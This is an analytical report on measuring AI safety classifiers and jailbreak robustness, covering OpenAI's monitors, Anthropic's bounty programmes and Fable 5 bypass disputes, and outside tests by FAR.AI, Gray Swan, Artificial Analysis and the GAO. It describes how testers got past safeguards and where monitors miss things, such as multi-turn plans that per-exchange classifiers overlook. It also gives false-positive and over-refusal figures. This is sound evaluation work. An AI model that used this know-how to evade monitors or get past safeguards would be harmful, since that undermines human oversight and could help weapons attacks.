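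Disease names seem to have caused many of the false alarms. Five of the six models blocked a project on malaria control in mosquitoes, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio could read the reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-safeguard. In most runs, that reasoning covered whether the work was dual-use, but the model still classified a hazardous task as harmless 84% of the time.

LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks were unfamiliar to some of the models. Several had training on weapons of mass destruction in general but not on biological reasoning, and only Llama Guard 4's list of harms explicitly mentions biological weapons. LatchBio argues that the test is fair anyway because such weapons are a central concern of AI developers. The format was also unusual, and in some runs long genetic sequences caused WildGuard to repeat a phrase or invent more sequence instead of giving a verdict.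 The test shows that these models can't be relied on to find a hazard buried in technical data. It doesn't measure how often they would miss a plain request for help with a weapon, and LatchBio warns against applying the results to the full safeguards of frontier developers.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI has published some figures for the classifiers that guard its own models. The monitor for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, was an earlier version of the cascade around GPT-5.6. Its first tier classified whether content was about biology, and its second was a reasoning model that decided whether the user could see the answer. The monitor checked users' messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the agent's final answers.

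OpenAI tested the two tiers on different data. For the topical classifier, it used prompts and answers that resembled real traffic, with synthetic labels for whether they concerned biology. It chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology. The measured recall was 96.0% and the precision 73.7%, so about a quarter of the conversations this classifier flagged weren't about biology. Those mistakes did little harm, because the reasoning model examined each flagged conversation before anything was blocked. The missed 4% could be more serious, because the reasoning model never saw them. But the recall figure covers all biology, including homework, and recall on dangerous conversations could be higher or lower.

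The test for the reasoning model was deliberately difficult, with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use research. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their labels against one another. Recall was 83.8% and precision 64.7%, so the monitor missed about one in six of the examples it should have flagged, and more than a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. Recall was probably higher on less difficult examples.

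Calculating a false-positive rate from these figures requires knowing what share of the test examples were harmful. The monitor flagged about 46% of the acceptable examples if half the test set was harmful, and about 5% if a tenth was. Neither rate would apply to ordinary biology questions, because OpenAI had chosen the acceptable examples for their difficulty too.

A year later, OpenAI reported a recall of 94.8% for GPT-5.6, but this isn't good evidence of improvement because the examples and the threshold may both have differed.

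OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a first tier of several topical classifiers, some of which read the main model's activations. A flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the second tier, which should raise recall but gives the second tier more work. The second tier is now a specially trained reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The test examples included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in traffic. Subject experts and OpenAI employees validated the examples.

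In 2025, OpenAI reported recall and precision for each tier. It now reports the performance of the two tiers together and describes the reasoning model alone only as "comparable" to the one for GPT-5.5. The combined measurement is closer to what a user experiences, but it doesn't show which tier is responsible for a miss. OpenAI also tested the main model on harmless biology prompts without the monitor. GPT-6 Astra avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.8% of them, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any false alarms from the monitor would add to these refusals.

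### What each design can measure

| | BioTIER | LatchBio's test | OpenAI's 2025 test of its reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | 15 specialists | Published studies and fictional scenarios | Past jailbreaks and borderline cases, with labels from biology experts |
| System under test | Whole system, through an API | Six guard models, reading only the request | One tier of a developer's monitor |
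| Harmless science | 144 prompts, including 84 on ordinary subjects | 40 routine research tasks | Borderline cases |

Where a test's items come from affects which mistakes it can find. If a developer labels examples according to its own policy, a dangerous topic that the policy allows will never count as a miss. Outside specialists can expose such a gap, as the secret theme in BioTIER may have done. But only the developer has real traffic and a record of the jailbreaks that worked, so its examples may be closer to the requests its classifiers receive.

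Testing the whole system shows what a user can obtain, but a main model that refuses well can hide a weak classifier. Claude's high refusal rates on BioTIER therefore don't establish the recall of Anthropic's classifiers. LatchBio tested classifiers on their own, but not the ones that frontier developers use. OpenAI's 2025 figures cover part of a real frontier safeguard, but they are a poor guide to how it handles ordinary science because the test concentrated on borderline cases.

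A developer could fill much of this gap by running BioTIER on its own system and recording which layer stopped each prompt. This would measure the classifiers' recall on direct questions and their false-positive rate on harmless biology, using labels that the developer didn't choose. But BioTIER has only 84 prompts on ordinary subjects, so even if the classifiers flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

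There is less evidence on chemistry than on biology. BioTIER includes some questions about toxins, but SecureBio lists chemical risks among its plans for expansion, and LatchBio's tasks are all biological. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra covers both subjects. But when OpenAI assesses how dangerous its models are, it prioritizes biology, which it considers the more severe threat, and uses those results as an indicator for chemistry too. A classifier may not score similarly on the two subjects, since it may have learned from very different examples of each.

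## Red teaming commissioned by developers

BioTIER and most of the other tests described so far use fixed prompts. Real attackers change a prompt when a classifier blocks it, so developers also pay people to attack their systems and adapt as they go. This kind of red teaming produces a count of the successful attacks that a particular group found with a certain amount of effort, not a measure of recall. The count depends on the group's skill, their pay and the definition of success.

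### The Constitutional Classifiers protocol

Anthropic has used much the same protocol on several generations of classifiers, which makes its results easier to compare than most. Sharma and colleagues ran the first version on their prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none found a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten target questions. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a less restrictive system to the public for a week, in a challenge with eight levels. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

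Cunningham and colleagues used the same basic design to test four later systems and published the results in January 2026. Participants had to find one strategy that would get a guarded Claude model to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in the earlier tests, a language model graded each answer against a rubric of key points, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

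The researchers call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. This cut-off oddly includes an attack that gets six half-detailed answers but excludes one that gets five complete answers, however dangerous they are.

Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants reported how long each attack took to develop. The researchers measured total effort by counting queries, but only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This excluded people who were using the access for other purposes, but it could also exclude an attacker skilled enough to avoid the classifiers most of the time.

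### Results for four systems

The table gives the counts that Cunningham and colleagues report, with exact 95% intervals calculated from them. The intervals assume that the number of vulnerabilities follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events.

| System | Main model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
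|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 1 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0 |
| Cascade with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0 |

The observed rate for the newest system is about a quarter of the rate for the oldest, but the two intervals overlap heavily. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two counts directly. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in these two systems. The newest system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22%. If the systems were equally vulnerable per query, each of the 14 would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest one. The probability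 that at most one would do so is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

Even if the newest system were no better, a result this favourable to it would therefore occur about one time in seven. If testers had sent twice as many queries to both systems and found vulnerabilities at the same rates, the chance would have been about one in 29.

The evidence is somewhat stronger that the move to exchange classifiers, which all three newer systems share, helped. Together, these systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, the probability of so few would be about 0.045, by the same method. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the systems differ in other ways too.

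Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and shifted money from narrow attacks to universal ones. These changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the counts understate the improvement. The effect of using different main models is harder to judge. A more capable model may give fuller answers once jailbroken, or it may refuse more often on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

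The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. The researchers estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours sending the newest system 198,000 queries, which is almost two a minute. Testers can't invent new attacks that quickly, so most of the queries must have been variations on earlier ones or parts of longer conversations. The number of independent ideas was therefore far smaller. If one tester or one idea led to several of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system, the intervals in the table are too narrow.

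Discovery times are also hard to interpret. The four attacks that answered all eight questions on the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the first cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the newest system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the newest system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the longest of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if all come from the same distribution, so the comparison favours the system with the fewest vulnerabilities.

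The reported times also leave out testers who failed. The person who broke the newest system reported 30 hours of work, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours for that one result. The smaller figure is a better guide to how long an attack takes a skilled person, and the larger to how often an ordinary participant succeeds. Neither is a good estimate of the time a team of specialists with their own software would need.

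### When testers find no universal jailbreak

Cunningham and colleagues' main claim about the newest system is that nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. This standard is stricter than the definition they take from Sharma and colleagues, which requires a universal jailbreak to work consistently on only a majority of the target questions. An attack that reliably answers six of the eight questions meets that definition. The one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system may therefore be a universal jailbreak under that definition.

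Even under the stricter standard, a clean result is weak evidence of improvement. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer everything and none did so with the newest, but testers sent the oldest system three and a half times as many queries. If such attacks were equally common per query in both systems, the chance that all four would occur in the oldest system's test is (695/893)⁴, or about 37%.

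If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three, finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of up to roughly one every 580 hours. Five people working full time would put in 580 hours in about three weeks, which a criminal group or a government could easily do.

The limit also depends on future attackers resembling the participants, an assumption that failed for the first cascade. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries to that system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty alone would have led Anthropic to underestimate the best attackers.

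Low pay may be part of the reason. If the single high-risk finding on the newest system had earned the full $35,000, that would average about $20 per hour across all the testing, not counting smaller rewards for narrower attacks. Someone who can break a frontier safeguard can probably earn more elsewhere, unless they are confident of winning a reward.

The clean result does support the more limited claim that people like these participants, with the same access and incentives, would probably need hundreds of hours of combined work to find an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions. The result is more reassuring because similar testers had succeeded against the older systems. By Kaur's argument, the failure of a team that had never broken anything would provide little reassurance.

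### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted organisations. Fable has additional safeguards, and Anthropic's published red teaming of them focuses on cyberattacks. To count as a jailbreak in these tests, an attack usually had to make the model complete an offensive task, such as exploiting a software vulnerability, rather than answer a question.

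In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic explains that it chose tasks its older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If an attack on Fable failed, the safeguards were therefore probably the reason, not a lack of skill in the main model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
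|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty run with the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks; no reliable completion of long tasks |
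| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, then about five days on another method | A working browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single questions |

The figure of 1,000 hours comes from a test of Opus 4.8, not Fable. Opus 4.8 had the same external classifier as Fable and an activation probe trained on the same data, but each model needs its own probe, so an attack could affect the two probes differently. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the thousand hours as evidence for Fable's safeguards without mentioning that the test used a different model. Anthropic discloses this in the system card, where it also notes that participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or return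 to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

The private bounty tested Fable itself, but it was too small to add much evidence. About one attempt in 50,000 succeeded in the public competition, and at that rate 2,000 submissions would have only about a 4% chance of producing any success. Anthropic has since continued the private programme with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged in a difficult task. This fits the suspicion that prizes alone don't hold skilled attackers' attention for long.

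The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they extended it so that Fable sometimes carried out several steps of a malicious task. They couldn't yet get Fable to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warns that these times don't measure how robust Fable is compared with other models, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. An attacker who already had suitable methods might have needed less time.

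The institute's first success also shows the limits of testing with known jailbreaks. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful questions about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none. But people who could adapt their attempts got answers to broadly similar questions within hours. A developer with only the partner's results would have had good reason to think the classifiers were almost impossible to bypass on single questions.

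Two other firms had no success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task, and ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of its tasks, though it found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently. The 10a Labs result is weak evidence of reliability by itself because, by the rule of three, 20 hours without a success is compatible with an average of one success every seven hours.

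Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It worked on one short task at a time, for up to 400 turns, and could go back or start again after a block. It got Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Unlike many of the other tests, this one shows that the same attacker could defeat weaker safeguards. However, Anthropic had also used attacks from automated red teamers to train the cyber classifiers. If those attacks resembled the ones in the test, the 5% may understate how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed.

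### Disputes after the launch

Within three days of the release, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities, so it suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

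Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the bypass worked only on requests that were probably harmless, which the classifiers block as a safety margin. This is a reasonable argument about the harm from this report, but it doesn't show that the same bypass would have failed on more dangerous requests. Anthropic does say that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models.

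Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% figure measures how well the company fixed a known weakness, not what share of unreported attacks the classifier would catch.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports another disagreement, over a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. The two sides could agree on what the model wrote and still disagree on whether the safeguard had failed. As of 30 June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and said expert testing was continuing.

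### From universal to critical jailbreaks

To settle such disputes, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which it works.
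- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, where 4 is "critical". Anthropic can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores. OpenAI also considers breadth when it rates jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra.

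The scale is useful for deciding how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but finding no critical jailbreak is a weaker result than finding no universal one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that specialists took months to develop and reported in confidence would score zero for discoverability, so it might rank below critical. Yet a well-funded attacker could discover the same jailbreak and keep it secret.

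The severity of a jailbreak can also change even if the model's behaviour does not. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the vulnerability, this jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Two clean results from different years may therefore be based on different standards.

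Outside testers tested the Fable 5.1 model itself. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 25 hours of testing, so it is much weaker evidence than the longer campaigns. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

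Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable had answered only requests that its policy permits. It judged that one case involved only finding and fixing a vulnerability. Of the other ten, six produced no working exploit. Four did, but Anthropic attributes the critical steps to a second, less capable model that the testers had used alongside Fable.

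Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little to the danger, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this. The classifiers may have worked as intended and still let through material that contributed to an exploit. The count of successful jailbreaks then depends on how Anthropic, which was judging its own product, assigns responsibility.

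Gray Swan used its own tasks and an automated attacker to test Fable 5.1, so Anthropic had less influence over the questions. The attacker obtained no working exploit in 24 scenarios with known vulnerabilities. It obtained useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use questions. The exact 95% interval for the dual-use success rate is 0.2% to 7.0%. For the harmful questions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%. These limits apply only to this attacker and similar questions. They don't cover attacks by the institute's experts, who tested Fable 5, and the published robustness tests of Fable 5.1 include no comparable results.

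In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as those of Fable 5.1, again with no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The company had temporarily widened the safety margin while it worked to reduce false positives. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) called Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards "strong" and gave this as the reason Anthropic could offer the model to all users.

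## Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic itself decided whether the breaks testers reported against Fable 5.1 counted as failures. Outside organisations can avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the requests, running the attacks and grading the answers themselves. But their tests, like BioTIER, usually measure the whole safeguard rather than the classifiers alone. Four organisations published such tests in the second half of 2026.

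### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tried one collection of jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Language models wrote most of the requests. Half are technical requests that don't state a harmful purpose, and two specialists reviewed each one. The other half are openly harmful, and no specialist reviewed them.

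The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500. Testing then had three stages:

1. The researchers tried each jailbreak on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 requests, again requiring half to succeed.
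3. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests. A jailbreak that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as universal for that subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
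| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

A jailbreak counts if it was universal in at least one subject. By that standard, 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert also found no such jailbreak for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Test conditions were nearly identical for the four models. In the first stage, FAR.AI ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks, easier to jailbreak.

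FAR.AI used three automated graders to check whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful content in a rubric modelled on Anthropic's. Its staff compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology.

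If the graders missed successes at random at that rate, a biological jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and would reach the 75% standard less than one time in ten. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, because the expert's combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3.

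Grading errors are less likely to explain the clean results of Claude and GPT. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed cases.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

For Grok and Gemini, the cost in the table is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. This method gives no answer when the number found is zero, so for the other two models the researchers turned to a second calculation. It assumes an attacker who tests jailbreaks one at a time and stops at the first universal one:

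expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests, then runs a full test on 103 requests for the share s that do well enough. The pool contains N jailbreaks, of which W are expected to pass both steps, so the attacker must go through N/W jailbreaks to find one that passes. R raises the cost if the successful jailbreaks are near copies of one another, because there are then fewer distinct ones to find.

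If no jailbreak succeeds, W is zero and the calculated cost is infinite, so the researchers set W to 3 in that case, following the rule of three. After a thousand failures, up to three in every thousand jailbreaks could still be universal, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost $14,200.

This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If three jailbreaks in a thousand were universal, about one attacker in ten would find one for less than a tenth of the average cost. The random jailbreaks came from more than 100 million possible combinations, so at that rate there would be about 300,000 undiscovered universal jailbreaks.

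The $14,200 seems to be a common ceiling that reflects the size of the experiment rather than any particular model's strength, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same figure appears for every model and subject in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the eight-request screening, even though skipping it makes Grok several times more expensive to break.

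In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes a more than hundredfold difference in cost between models. This figure compares the simple average for Grok with the bound from the second calculation. If the second calculation is used for both, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. The bound is still 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini.

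The ranking of subjects by cost depends more on the method of calculation than the ranking of models does. Cyber was the cheapest subject to jailbreak on Grok by simple average, at $24, but by the second calculation it was the most expensive of the four that could be broken, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near copies of each other. The technical paper doesn't support FAR.AI's claim in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one subject to count, and none found at random was universal in biology.

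All these figures cover only API charges for someone who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing accounts that a developer closes. But an attacker with the expert's skill would need far fewer attempts than a random search.

Every attack was *static*, meaning the testers fixed its text in advance and didn't change it after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on so many requests, although they can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said explicitly that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

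Testers who could adapt their attacks did better. The UK AI Security Institute's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking within hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk about his team's work with frontier developers, reports that the team succeeded against every model it tested, although the attacks had become much harder to build. FAR.AI's results are therefore strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, but much weaker evidence of how hard the other two were to break.

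The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. They argue that this should matter little because jailbreaks no longer make capable models much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had found that jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but that was an older model.

FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them. A new version can be more or less vulnerable than the last. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations produced on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other subject.

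### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Gray Swan, the security firm that ran some of Anthropic's bounties, publishes results for newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes separate benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons, each covering 54 models. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations, and the unit is the chance of a break within one attempt. The results for three models released in November 2026 were:

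| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about four times Astra's in chemistry and twice Astra's in biology. These differences are smaller than those FAR.AI found, but the two sets of results measure different things. Suppose a tester tries 100 jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. If one jailbreak works on every request and the other 99 on none, the average success rate is 1%. If each jailbreak works on exactly one request, the average is also 1%. FAR.AI's method would find a universal jailbreak only in the first case.

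The average is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of a break after about 49 attempts at Astra's chemical safeguards, or 12 at Neon's. Gray Swan's own contest data suggest that attempts are far from independent. In a competition from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. If attempts were independent, anyone who sent 100 messages at that rate would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any.

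Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but participants averaged more than 1,200 each, so differences in skill probably explain much of the gap. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks, which suggests that they reused methods that worked. The 2.8% therefore doesn't represent either a typical participant, who broke nothing, or a skilled one. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

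Gray Swan takes the attacks in its benchmarks from such contests, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. These attacks should be more inventive than ones that a program assembles at random. But an attack developed against one model may fail on the next for superficial reasons that its inventor could quickly fix, so a new model's score may overstate its robustness. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

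Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies whose models it rates. Anthropic is a client, and Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The firm publishes an independence policy. The ties are a reason for another organisation to repeat the tests, though they don't show that any result is wrong.

### Refusals balanced against useful answers

A model could get a perfect score from FAR.AI by refusing everything. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 addresses this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, because its harmful requests all involve things that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction or child abuse.

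The weighting affects how much each kind of mistake lowers a model's score. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 87, as would a model that refused 80% and answered all the harmless ones. A hospital and a children's app would choose differently between these models, but neither could use the score to decide because it is the same for both.

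The index draws on five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones, including OR-Bench, which Sharma and colleagues used to limit false positives. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to test whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. It plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions, so a high score is currently better evidence that a model behaves well under common attacks than that it can resist expert attackers.

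The testers access closed models through the developer's own endpoint, the interface through which it sells access, so the results include any classifiers the developer runs there. They run open-weight models on their own computers without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker can do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a difference between a closed and an open model may then come from the classifiers, the main models' training, or both. A company that ran the open model behind a good guard model might get a much better result.

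Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model. This is closer to measuring classifiers than anything in the FAR.AI or Gray Swan results, but it doesn't give the classifiers' recall. An output classifier has no harmful answer to catch if the model refuses first, so a developer with an excellent classifier and a cautious model could show very few refusals by the service. And when the service blocks a request before the model answers, the results don't show whether the model would have refused. The split also depends on the labels that a service returns, and Anthropic's are sometimes ambiguous.

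Artificial Analysis developed the index's accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release their own models. Gray Swan is among more than 20 other supporters. These industry partners helped identify which harms the index should cover first, so companies that it may rank have had some influence on what it covers.

### Four covert tests by a government agency

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested whether its staff could obtain a workable plan for an attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes the tests. Staff tried a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties on two of the chatbots, and a scenario about damaging the electrical grid on the other two.

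All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. In every case the investigators set off safeguards, such as refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, and then got around them with common methods. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It concluded that the information in them wasn't new, but the chatbots had combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

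*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design in more detail. GAO chose the four chatbots by their popularity in the United States and assigned them to the scenarios at random. The investigators first used prompts prepared from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded only after they began responding to each chatbot's answers. They would have ended a test after 24 working hours without a result. They built nothing and couldn't verify every step, and they judged whether a person could probably carry out the plan, not whether the attack would succeed.

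The prepared prompts failed and the improvised ones succeeded, so a test with only the prepared prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. The investigators still came away with a plan they considered usable. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can pass nearly every answer correctly by its own rules and still miss a plan that is spread across several answers.

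GAO's four tests can't be used to rank the chatbots. GAO doesn't disclose which chatbot produced which result, and each faced only one scenario, so a difference between two results could come from the chatbot, the scenario or the investigator's luck. The tests also can't establish a success rate. Even if they were repeated trials of a single system, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. And because every test used a chatbot, GAO didn't measure how long its investigators would have needed without one.

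GAO did not test biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, which further limits the conclusions. Its results are good evidence that a patient person without specialist tools could get around the general safeguards of four popular products, but poor evidence about the classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. GAO does have an advantage over the other testers, because it has no commercial stake in the results.

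### Why the rankings differ

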